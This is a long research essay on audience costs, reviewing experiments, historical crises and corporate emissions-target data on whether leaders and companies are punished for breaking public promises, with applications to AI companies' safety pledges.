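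Trager and Vavreck treat approval as a reasonable guide to a president's chances of re-election, but they also cite a 2004 study by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans that casts doubt on the link. It found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in office longer after winning a war than after losing one. Selection effects might explain this, because leaders may avoid the wars that would damage them most. But Trager and Vavreck also consider the possibility that international crises have little effect on democratic elections. If so, a president could lose 16 points in a survey like Tomz's and still keep his job.

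## Are they punishing the broken word or the policy?

People are probably punishing both the broken word and the policy, although the best-known survey can't show how much of each. In Tomz's experiment, the president who backs down has threatened a foreign country with war and then broken his word, while the president who stays out has done neither. A respondent who dislikes threats might disapprove of the first president for the threat alone.

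*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, illustrates the problem with two imaginary voters. A hawk wants military action and disapproves when none comes, while a dove disapproves of any threat. Either could disapprove without caring whether the president keeps his word. The dove is the bigger problem for Tomz's result. A hawk should be unhappy with both presidents because neither sends troops, so most of her disapproval cancels out when we subtract one group's from the other's. The dove's disapproval remains in the 16-point difference because only one president makes a threat.

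Tomz also asked people to explain their answers. Levy and colleagues report that 72 percent attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure falls to 61 percent without those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation. This is decent evidence that the broken word mattered, but it doesn't show how many of the 16 points were due to the broken word.

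### Why the difference matters

The inconsistency cost is the part of the punishment for saying one thing and doing another, and the policy cost is the part for the action itself, whatever the leader said before. A policy cost can stop a leader from doing something unpopular even if he promised nothing, so only the inconsistency cost gives him an extra reason to keep a promise.

In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Kertzer and Brutger apply this distinction to threats. They argue that audiences can punish a leader for being inconsistent and also for threatening force at all, and they call the second punishment a belligerence cost. A leader incurs it by making the threat and doesn't recover it by carrying the threat out, so it is a sunk cost and gives him no reason to follow through. If 6 of Tomz's 16 points were for belligerence, for example, only the other 10 would discourage the president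 from backing down.

Kertzer and Brutger used an experiment to separate the two costs and concluded that earlier surveys may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The balance between the two costs also depended on who the leader's supporters were. A president would lose approval for making a threat if most supporters were doves, and for failing to act if most were hawks.

A public could punish retreat even if it didn't value consistency. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, model citizens who care only about how much territory their country ends up with and the costs of war. These citizens do best if they are less willing to keep a leader who starts a crisis and then settles than one who never starts it. Otherwise, leaders with no intention of fighting would start crises in the hope of a concession. Whether the citizens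 should also prefer a leader who fights to one who settles depends on the status quo and the costs of war. A survey like Tomz's would find an audience cost in such a country, but its leader might have no political reason to carry out a threat, because his citizens might punish him at least as much for fighting.

### Breaking a promise to stay out

Levy and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a broken safety pledge because it includes a president who promises restraint and then acts. In summer 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays people for small tasks. The respondents were younger, more educated and more often male than the country as a whole. They read about the same kind of invasion as in Tomz's survey. The president said either that the United States would stay out or that it would send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued,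 and he either sent troops or did not.

| What the president said | Approval if he sends no troops | Approval if he sends troops |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The United States will send troops | 29% | 53% |

We can isolate the effect of the broken word by comparing presidents who took the same action. Among those who sent no troops, approval was 22 points lower for the president who had threatened to send them. Among those who sent troops, it was 12 points lower for the president who had promised not to. Respondents had no clear preference between the two policies, since approval of a president who kept his word was 51 percent if he stayed out and 53 percent if he sent troops.

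The belligerence cost could explain why one drop is larger than the other. Suppose that breaking a promise or threat lowers approval by *i* points, and that making a threat lowers it by *b* points more than promising to stay out does. The president who backs out of a threat loses both amounts, so *i* + *b* = 22. The president who breaks a promise to stay out loses only *i*, but the president we compare him with made a threat and loses *b*, so *i* − *b* = 12. The inconsistency cost is therefore 17 points and the belligerence cost is 5.

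This calculation assumes that the two costs can be added together, and other explanations are possible. Levy and colleagues found that respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that new information had changed the president's mind when he went in than when he backed out. They also suggest that some people may have understood the promise to stay out as temporary.

The 12-point drop, however, comes from comparing a president who broke a promise with one who kept his, so part of it may be credit the second president got for keeping his word. It is not quite an audience cost, because no group read about a president who said nothing beforehand. The equivalent test for AI would compare a company that broke a promise not to build a model with one that announced the model and then built it.

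*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a later replication of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. People again punished a president for backing out of a threat, but again they were no less supportive of a president who went in after promising to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. The preprint suggests that inconsistency may matter less than scholars thought, or only in some periods and contexts. Takei's 2025 experiment on assurances supports the opposite conclusion. The evidence that people punish broken promises of restraint is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they punish empty threats.

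### Dishonest or incompetent?

Levy and colleagues also asked respondents about the president's competence. Backing out of a threat raised the share who called him incompetent by more than 30 points, but breaking a promise to stay out raised it by only 8. The share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points in both cases. So respondents thought breaking the promise would damage the country's credibility, but few took it as a sign that the president was bad at his job.

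Leaders who back down may lose support mostly because they seem incompetent. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) reports that people punish leaders more for seeming incompetent than for being inconsistent or belligerent. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a political science blog post summarising the research, adds that existing work overestimates audience costs.

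Whether this undermines the theory depends on why the leader seems incompetent. If people think he is less able because he broke his word, as Smith's model predicts, he can avoid that loss by keeping his word, so he still has a reason to do so. If they think less of him because he made a foolish threat, keeping his word may not help. In either case, fear of looking incompetent may do much less to hold a leader to a promise of restraint, since breaking one did little to make the president look incompetent.

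### When people already have a view

Chaudoin's experiment avoids the problem with Tomz's comparison by having the president do the same thing in every version. According to the draft, Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 people through Mechanical Turk in 2012. They read about Arena Inc., a fictional American maker of metal brackets that was losing customers to a cheaper European competitor. In the story, some analysts wanted the president to restrict imports so that Arena would not have to lay off workers.

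Chaudoin then randomly varied the argument against restrictions. One group read that restrictions would violate trade agreements with Europe, which would sue at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Another read that they would eliminate jobs at construction companies, a third read that they would have unspecified adverse consequences, and a fourth read no opposing argument. In every version, the president imposed the restrictions.

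Approval was 68.8 percent among people who read no opposing argument and 58.0 percent among those who read about the broken agreements, or 10.8 points lower. The argument about construction jobs lowered approval by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. On average, then, people objected more to a broken agreement than to a threat to other people's jobs.

Later in the survey, Chaudoin asked respondents whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. The table shows their approval of the president, grouped by answer.

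| Government should ... trade | No opposing argument | Broken agreements | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Neither encourage nor discourage | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Discourage | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

Chaudoin concluded that people with firm views on a policy react little when they learn that it breaks a commitment. Supporters of free trade already have a reason to dislike the restrictions, and opponents of free trade like them too much to mind the broken commitment. The table shows that views on trade affected approval more than the broken agreements did. Before anyone mentioned an agreement, approval was 38 points higher among people who wanted less trade than among people who wanted more.

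It is less clear that the groups reacted differently to the broken agreements. Even the 14-point drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The p-values imply that the drop was about 9 points larger among people with no opinion than among supporters of trade, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the groups could have reacted equally. Approval among people with no opinion also fell 7.6 points when they read the argument with no specific content, so they may have been responding partly to hearing any objection.

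Chaudoin ran a second survey to check the result. Half the respondents first answered questions that linked trade to American job losses, which should have made them think harder about the policy. News of the broken agreements then lowered their approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points for everyone else. This supports the conclusion, but the questions may not have worked as intended. They should have made import restrictions more popular, yet among people who read no opposing argument, approval was about 4 points lower for those who answered the questions than for those who didn't.

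### What else people dislike about a broken agreement

Someone who objects to breaking a trade agreement may care about more than honesty. In another survey of about 500 people, Chaudoin gave different groups different reasons to object: the country would be going back on its word, Europe would retaliate, or the WTO's court would rule the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. Chaudoin considers retaliation and illegality slightly more persuasive, but the sample was too small to rank the three. When a company breaks a voluntary pledge, there is usually no court to rule against it or trading partner to retaliate, so critics may only be able to object that the company broke its word.

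The policy itself clearly mattered in Kenya, which joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2005. After violence over the 2007 presidential election, the court began proceedings against six politicians from both sides. In a January 2012 poll that Chaudoin cites, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the six, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. Kenya had made the same promise on behalf of both regions. Chaudoin thinks the difference very likely came from how people felt about the accused politicians.

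The Paris Agreement of 2015 is closer to an AI safety pledge than a trade agreement is, because each country sets its own emissions target and faces no formal penalty for missing it. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested whether people stop supporting the agreement when other countries fall short, using 3,000 respondents in China and 3,007 in the United States. Respondents cared how much other countries contributed, but learning that others had failed to cut their emissions was unlikely to undermine their support. An AI company that drops a pledge because its competitors are less careful may therefore find the public less sympathetic than it expects. The comparison is loose, though, because the study measured support for an agreement, not willingness to punish someone who breaks it.

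People can react to a broken agreement only if they understand what it means. In *The First Image Reversed*, Bearce and Cook (2015) tested whether news about international institutions affects opinion, using more than 1,200 Americans. Learning whether the government had joined free trade agreements had a weak effect on average, and a stronger one among people more motivated to follow the issue. Learning whether the United Nations Security Council had authorised a military action had a stronger effect, even among people who knew little about the subject. The study didn't test broken promises, but a safety framework full of capability thresholds is probably harder to follow than a vote on a war, so many people may not react even if they hear that a company has changed one.

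### Excuses and substitutes

A leader who breaks a promise can try to persuade people that circumstances changed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in 2012 with a president who makes a threat, receives new information and backs down. Levy and colleagues report that 39 percent approved of him, compared with 33 percent for a president who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, but the excuse at least removed the audience cost.

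Levy and colleagues found an even larger effect in their own survey. In some versions, the president learned that intervening was not in the country's interests, and military experts agreed. Approval of a president who backed out of a threat to intervene then rose from 29 to 65 percent, 14 points higher than for one who had said he would stay out and did. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, equivalent information in favour of intervening raised approval from 41 to 51 percent, nearly the same as the 53 percent for one who had threatened to intervene and did.

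These results seem to conflict with Trager and Vavreck's experiment, in which an explanation made no difference. But the president in that experiment only gave his opinion that force was not in the country's interests at the time. He didn't point to anything new, and no experts backed him up. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the punishment.

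Outside a survey, a leader also has to persuade people that the new information is real. *Strategies of Contestation* points out that governments accused of breaking international rules defend themselves in public to limit the political damage, and that their justifications can affect opinion. An AI company could do the same, as Anthropic did when it cited competition to justify withdrawing its pause pledge. Outsiders can see that competition has increased, but they can't easily check a company's claim that its own tests show a model is safe.

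Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in 2019 that leaders can also reduce audience costs by replacing the promised action with a different one. For example, a president who threatened to send troops might impose sanctions instead, and a company that promised to stop training might publish more of its safety tests. The substitute should appeal most to people who cared about the purpose of the promise and think the substitute serves it. Someone who believes that only a pause would make AI safe has little reason to accept published tests instead.

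### Who will punish, shrug or applaud?

Suppose a company promises not to release an AI model and then releases it. The people who most wanted it held back will probably complain the loudest, but much of their anger will be about the release itself rather than the broken promise. If they already thought badly of the company, their opinion of it also may not fall much further.

People who want to use the model may applaud the company for breaking its promise, or at least forgive it. In Chaudoin's survey, 89 percent of those who wanted less trade approved of the import restrictions even after reading that the restrictions broke an agreement. The company can expect an even friendlier reaction if it gives a believable reason for changing its mind.

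If Chaudoin is right about who reacts, a broken promise is most likely to change the minds of people who have no firm view about the model. They have no strong reason to excuse the company and have not already condemned it. But people who don't care much about an issue are also less likely to hear that a company has broken its promise, which makes it harder to rely on them to enforce it. A newspaper or a rival company would have to tell them, and they would have to find the accusation more convincing than the company's explanation.

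## Do leaders pay for empty threats in practice?

Audiences have seldom visibly punished leaders for empty threats. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched international crises since 1945 for signs of audience costs and found hardly any. Defenders of the theory reply that the selection effect hides most of these costs.

Snyder and Borghard chose crises in which the theory was most likely to hold, such as those where a democracy gave an authoritarian state a clear ultimatum. The most convincing evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use force. Such a public would have wanted the leader to back down, so it could only have been punishing him for breaking his word. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear case of this.

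### Why audience costs might be rare

Leaders seldom make threats clear enough for others to tell whether they backed down. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study by the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat in the twentieth-century crises it examined that committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders typically warned of "grave consequences" without saying what they would do, when, or in response to exactly which act.

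Leaders keep threats vague because they are still finding out how far the other side will go, and committing too early may lead to a war that neither side wanted. Vagueness also lets a leader back down by saying that the opponent's action was not the kind he had warned about, or that a small step such as an Olympic boycott fulfilled the threat. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were discovered, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that the administration had said it would act but not how, so a naval blockade might be enough.

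Audiences also seem to care more about what a leader does than about whether he does what he said. The few hints of audience costs that Snyder and Borghard found came from crises where the public was already hawkish and had pushed the leader into making the threat. In those crises it is hard to tell anger at an empty threat from anger at a weak policy.

People worry about their country's reputation, but they may worry just as much when their leader has made no threat. In November 1979, Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. By January 1980, 58 percent of Americans thought President Carter should have taken stronger action. On 8 April, 71 percent agreed that the crisis was making the United States look weak and helpless. Later that month, Carter publicly threatened military action to free the hostages, then launched a rescue mission that failed. He took no further military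 action, and in December the share who thought the country looked weak was 70 percent, almost the same as before the threat. The comparison is suggestive, but pollsters never asked whether people minded the gap between Carter's words and actions.

Finally, Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian leaders take a democratic leader's audience costs into account. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character rather than by the pressures on it. A dictator who thinks this way might attribute a president's threat to aggression and not consider how voters would react if the president backed down.

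### The Suez crisis

The clearest ultimatum Snyder and Borghard found was in 1956. That July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. The British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt so that they would have a pretext to seize the canal.

Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then told both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal within 12 hours, and told Egypt to let British and French troops take up positions along it. Britain and France said they would intervene with as much force as necessary if either side refused. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars and credit when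 the pound was already weak. The two governments declared a ceasefire on 6 November and began to withdraw.

Tomz's survey suggests that this should have badly hurt Eden's public approval, since respondents disapproved most when a president backed down after fighting had begun. But British polls from 1956 show that many people had not wanted Eden to fight at all.

| Date | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
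| September | Should Britain threaten to send troops to occupy the canal? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

In August, 59 percent approved of the government's handling of the crisis, and just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with the way Eden had handled it. Labour attacked him for using force, and critics accused him of lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. The few Conservatives who complained that he had stopped too soon had wanted a tougher policy from the beginning. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, although some of these Conservatives may have gently encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with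 Mollet rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March.

Suez is good evidence that a democratic leader can issue an ultimatum, back down and escape serious punishment. It is weaker evidence that there was no audience cost. Nobody can know how popular Eden would have been if he had never issued the ultimatum, and relief that the fighting was over may have hidden some annoyance at the broken threat. Mollet also had an excuse, because Britain had stopped without him when he wanted to continue.

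Even if there was a hidden audience cost, it did not help Eden convince Nasser. According to Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing films of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's threat was less believable because he had to answer to a public that did not want a war.

### What does a leader's caution prove?

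The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion about the great powers in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). His rule for choosing cases, quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, was that they had to involve great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and end without war. He argued that democratic leaders do not create audience costs on purpose, that their opponents ignore such costs when they do arise, and that other factors better explain how the crises ended.

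Trachtenberg says that leaders keep their threats vague or private because they don't want public opinion to limit their choices. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev replies that public opinion could limit them only if they would suffer politically for making a clear commitment and then abandoning it. Leaders who take care to avoid audience costs must therefore believe that the costs exist.

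Leaders can also have other reasons to be vague. A blunt threat may provoke the opponent or encourage an ally to start a fight. It may also upset people at home who don't want a war. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, President Eisenhower kept his threats against China vague to win over such people. When he said he might use tactical nuclear weapons, there was an outcry at home and abroad, and he softened his position again. Eisenhower was worried about being punished for making the threat, not for abandoning it. And if leaders avoid audience costs most of the time, those costs can't be making many of their threats believable.

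Slantchev also disputes how Trachtenberg reads particular crises. In 1911 the German foreign secretary stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and the government suffered serious political damage when it accepted what many Germans saw as a humiliating defeat. Slantchev thinks the theory predicts exactly this.

Slantchev makes a similar argument about India's border dispute with China, which led to war in 1962. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had kept the negotiations secret for years. When he published the diplomatic letters, the public was furious with China, and his government refused to make concessions. Slantchev concludes that publishing the letters ruled out a settlement that might have been reached quietly. Snyder and Borghard disagree. They think Nehru wanted a hard line anyway, and that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor,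 not because Nehru had staked his credibility.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an audience cost. Slantchev suggests that a leader can create one by persuading people that an issue matters, so that they punish him if he later gives way, even if they don't care whether he is consistent. If Nehru would have lost more support by conceding after publication than by conceding in secret, the difference is an audience cost under the definition used here. Snyder and Borghard would exclude that difference because they count only the punishment for breaking the threat. An AI company might create the same kind of cost by spending years telling its recruits that careless development is dangerous.

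### Do democracies make more successful threats?

Some researchers have looked for audience costs indirectly, by asking who wins disputes. If voters punish empty threats and democratic leaders depend on voters, democracies should win more often. *Audience costs and interstate crises* (Partell and Palmer, 1999), an early study of dispute data, reported strong support for Fearon's model, although military strength also mattered.

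Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data behind such studies and found the evidence weak. The data sets contained few successful threats by democracies. In many of the disputes, as Snyder and Borghard note, no leader had made a relevant threat, so the outcome was not evidence of whether threats work. Using data better suited to the question, Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

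Their result is a serious problem for the claim that democracies have an advantage, but a smaller one for the theory of audience costs. Slantchev points out that Fearon's model contains nothing about types of government. Fearon added the idea that democracies have stronger audiences as a plausible working hypothesis. That hypothesis may be wrong, since Weeks argues that many autocrats face audiences too, and some democratic leaders may have little to fear from theirs. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters need both widespread news media and a strong opposition to learn about a leader's foreign policy blunders. Comparing all democracies with all autocracies would miss these differences.

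### Can anyone test the theory?

Kenneth Schultz set out the selection effect in a 2001 article, arguing that the larger audience costs are, the less often we will see leaders incur them. The earlier example, in which war is worth between −100 and 50 to the leader, shows how badly this can mislead a historian if every leader makes the threat and every rival resists.

| Audience cost | Share of leaders who back down | Average punishment per threat |
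|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 50 | 33% | 16.7 |
| 90 | 7% | 6 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

A historian who added up the punishments leaders received for backing down could not tell an audience cost of 10 from one of 90. Finding no punishments could mean that the audience cost is zero, or that it is so high that leaders never back down. An absence of punished leaders therefore neither refutes nor supports the theory.

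Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that we can study what happens when they do. That is true, but the retreats we can study are the ones Schultz would expect to do leaders little political harm. Eden may be an example, because he retreated from a threat that much of the public had never liked.

The theory can be tested without observing punishment, because it also implies that leaders will worry about audience costs in private and that their opponents will take those costs into account. Schultz suggested looking for such reasoning in the historical record, and the recordings of Kennedy's meetings during the Cuban missile crisis contain some. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy said he should have told the Soviets the month before that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. He thought that doing nothing would be riskier because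 the United States had said it would not accept them.

Kennedy clearly worried about failing to do what he had said he would. Snyder and Borghard accept this but think he may have had foreign governments in mind rather than American voters. Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, but the American public was so hawkish that he might have faced that danger even if he had never issued a warning. The Soviet evidence supports the theory even less. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Nikita Khrushchev that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, and Khrushchev went ahead anyway. Slantchev treats Gromyko's advice as evidence that senior officials did think about American audiences. But Gromyko gave it well before Kennedy's warning, so he was predicting anger about the missiles, not about a broken threat.

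### Estimating the cost from behaviour

The table above also suggests a way round the selection effect. Audience costs of 10 and 90 lead to the same average punishment, but leaders back down in 60 percent of cases when the cost is 10 and in only 7 percent when it is 90. A researcher who knows how often countries start disputes and back down from them can therefore use a method called structural estimation to find the audience cost that best explains their behaviour.

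Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang used it in 2015 on disputes from 1919 to 1939. They modelled each crisis as a single event and assumed that a country's audience cost depended on how democratic it was. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped that assumption in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) and estimated a separate cost for each country, using monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007.

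In their model, each country in a pair chooses every month between peace (1), a threat or show of force (2) and an attack (3). The more hostile choice decides whether the pair is at peace, in a crisis or at war the following month. If *s* is the current state, and *a* and *b* are the choices of a country and its opponent, the country pays its audience cost when

*b* ≥ *s* > *a*

In a crisis, for example, *s* is 2. A country that chooses peace while its opponent keeps threatening incurs the cost, because 2 ≥ 2 > 1. If both choose peace, neither does.

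The method could have shown countries gaining by backing down, but every estimate was an audience cost. Democracies had higher costs than autocracies on average, though a country's democracy score was only weakly correlated with its cost (0.18). South Korea's cost, for example, was about the same as North Korea's. Countries with a free press tended to have higher costs, and countries with long-standing rivals had lower ones.

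Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then calculated what would happen if one country's audience cost rose. The percentages below count each pair of countries twice, once from each side.

| Effect of a higher audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
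| The two countries are at peace more of the time | 65% |

A country with a high audience cost is more likely to stand firm in a dispute, and its opponent is more likely to give way, so the country has more to gain by starting one. Its firmness also makes its opponent more careful. In most cases the opponent's caution has the larger effect and peace becomes more likely, but in 35 percent of cases peace becomes less likely. For example, if Lebanon's audience cost rose by one unit, the long-run probability of peace with Israel would fall by about 10 percentage points. The two countries would start fewer disputes, but those disputes would last longer.

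Kurizaki and Whang also found that higher audience costs make opponents back down more, but that countries with higher costs were less willing to start a dispute. The two studies cover different periods and use different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

These estimates account for the retreats that never happened, which case studies struggle to do. But they are only as good as the model, and its audience cost is broader than the one in Tomz's surveys. A country incurs it by giving way first, even if it never threatened anybody. The country also loses whatever the dispute was about, and the estimates may include that loss because the model has no separate term for it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deliberately leave open where the costs come from. Their results are evidence that governments act as if giving way would hurt them, which Snyder and Borghard would not deny, but the results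 can't show that anyone punishes governments for breaking their word.

### Where the dispute stands

Recent work has strengthened both sides. A 2024 seven-country replication by Bassan-Nygate and colleagues is strong evidence that people do mind empty threats. Reiter's 2025 work on loopholes in alliance treaties supports the view that governments avoid binding themselves in the first place.

The distinction between caring about policy and caring about consistency has also blurred. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) argue in *The accountability of politicians in international crises* that citizens should base punishments on the outcomes they want, and that these punishments need not match their opinion of each action. A public that cares only about results might therefore have good reason to punish a retreat it welcomed.

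The two sides disagree less about the size of the costs than their papers' titles suggest. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders may sometimes pay something for being inconsistent. But Fearon's model requires a cost that can grow until a leader would rather fight than back down. Even Slantchev, who defends the theory against its critics, doubts that leaders can often create a cost that large.

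## Do companies in other industries pay for broken public promises?

Companies in other industries usually seem to face little penalty for breaking public promises, mostly because few people find out. The best evidence comes from the emissions targets that companies set for 2020. Hundreds of companies missed or quietly dropped theirs, and researchers detected almost no penalty. Some companies have lost customers after a well-publicised reversal, as the American retailer Target did in 2025, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss was punishment for the broken promise.

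### What happened to the 2020 emissions targets

Finnair, Finland's national airline, set an emissions goal for 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when the year arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention the goal. Finnair had instead set new goals for 2025 and 2045.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked the outcomes of emissions targets at 1,041 companies, using the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate information from businesses. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

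| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported to the end and failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on the target before the end | 320 | 30.7% |

In total, 408 companies (39 percent) missed their targets or let them disappear. Some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for a later year, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But for those among the 320 that had promised to cut their emissions by a fixed amount, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from later emissions, and 63 percent would have missed. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

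The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure in their reports, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". The news media covered 48 of the successes but only three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. All three companies whose failures made the news had already admitted them.

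### What failing cost

Jiang and colleagues then compared the companies that failed with those that succeeded, before and after the results came out. Share prices did not move unusually in the three days around the release. Shareholders did not submit more environmental proposals, media coverage did not become more negative, and two rating agencies did not lower the companies' environmental scores. The one exception was MSCI, one of the agencies, which gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

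Setting the targets had brought rewards, however. After companies announced them, media sentiment and environmental scores improved significantly.

An audience cost is the penalty for breaking a promise compared with never making one. These comparisons don't quite measure that, because they are between companies that missed their targets and companies that met them. But if people treat a company that meets its target at least as well as one that never set a target, the audience cost can't be larger than the penalty these comparisons measure, which was too small to detect.

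The audience cost may even have been negative. If a company's environmental score rises by 3 points when it announces a target and doesn't fall when it misses, the company ends up 3 points ahead of one that polluted just as much and promised nothing. Companies seem to have noticed this, since those that set their first targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some may have announced targets without intending to meet them. We would expect this when breaches are so unlikely to be noticed that insincere companies gain by pledging.

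With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. Most of its data end in 2021, soon after the results came out, and it didn't look at sales. The selection effect could also have played a part, since companies that expected trouble if they failed may have taken care to succeed. Companies with more news coverage of their emissions did meet their targets more often and drop them less often, but they may have differed from other companies in other ways.

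Kraft Heinz and FedEx look different from the other companies whose failures made the news. Articles about them mentioned the missed targets in their headlines. Between the day before the article and ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than movements in the wider market would predict, and FedEx's did 4.2 percent worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news could easily have moved both share prices in that time, so this is only a hint that companies suffer when their failures are publicized. Both companies had been honest about missing their targets, so if publicity does hurt, it gives companies a reason to keep quiet about failing.

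Investors may not want companies to keep such promises, in which case they have little reason to punish companies for breaking them. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall when a company announced a target. Their earlier study had found no significant reaction, but it covered the announcements of only 90 companies. Prices fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently saw the targets as an expense and could tell which companies intended to meet them.

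### How people react when they notice

In experiments, people think less of companies that contradict themselves. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) gave participants conflicting information about a company's stated standards of social responsibility and its behaviour. The company seemed more hypocritical whichever came first, but the effect was larger when the statement came before the behaviour, as it does when a company breaks a pledge.

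People also buy less from companies that claim to behave responsibly when they don't, according to *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019), which draws on two experiments and ten years of data on 3,308 companies. Customers may be more forgiving of a broken pledge, because a false claim is closer to lying than a pledge that was made in good faith and missed.

The reasons a leader gives for a commitment also affect how people react when the leader abandons it. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, asked people to judge leaders who had taken a position for either moral or pragmatic reasons and then changed their minds. According to a University of Utah summary, the scenarios involved politicians' views on the death penalty and same-sex marriage. People judged leaders who abandoned a moral position to be more hypocritical, less effective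 and less worthy of support than those who abandoned a pragmatic one. The researchers had thought that people might admire a moral change of mind as courageous.

Fradera, who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society, adds that this held even among people who agreed with the leader's new view, and that some of the scenarios were about business. Kreps and colleagues argue that people reacted this way because they hear a moral stance as a stronger commitment. Both kinds of leader in the experiments changed their minds, so the difference between them doesn't measure the full audience cost, but it suggests that moral language can increase it. If a company releases a dangerous product after saying that doing so would be wrong, it will probably look worse than if it had said only that the product wasn't ready.

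Leaders still have a reason to use moral language. Kreps says a moral stance makes leaders look inspiring and persuasive at first and hurts them only if they change position.

Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies like this leave out details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from pandering. Leaders who supply those details might avoid seeming hypocritical. This criticism is fair, but it may not help companies much, because when a company drops a promise just as it becomes expensive to keep, the details are likely to make the company look less sincere.

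### Target's retreat from diversity

In January 2025 Target cut back its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. People of Color in Tech's *Target Is Still Struggling To Recover From Boycotts Over DEI Retreat* (2025) reports that the company ended its three-year DEI goals, a programme to stock more products from Black- and minority-owned businesses, and a set of racial equity initiatives that would conclude that year. Because the goals had a three-year term, Target was partly declining to renew its commitments. Many customers saw it as a reversal, and Black clergy led a boycott of more than 40 days during Lent.

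Visits to Target's stores began to fall within days of the announcement. Over the following eight weeks they averaged 6.2 percent below the previous year, according to figures from the analytics company Placer.ai published in Fortune (2025). In July visits were still down 3.8 percent. HR Grapevine's *Target suffers sales slump after move to end diversity commitments* (2025) reports that first-quarter sales at comparable stores also fell, by 3.8 percent from a year earlier.

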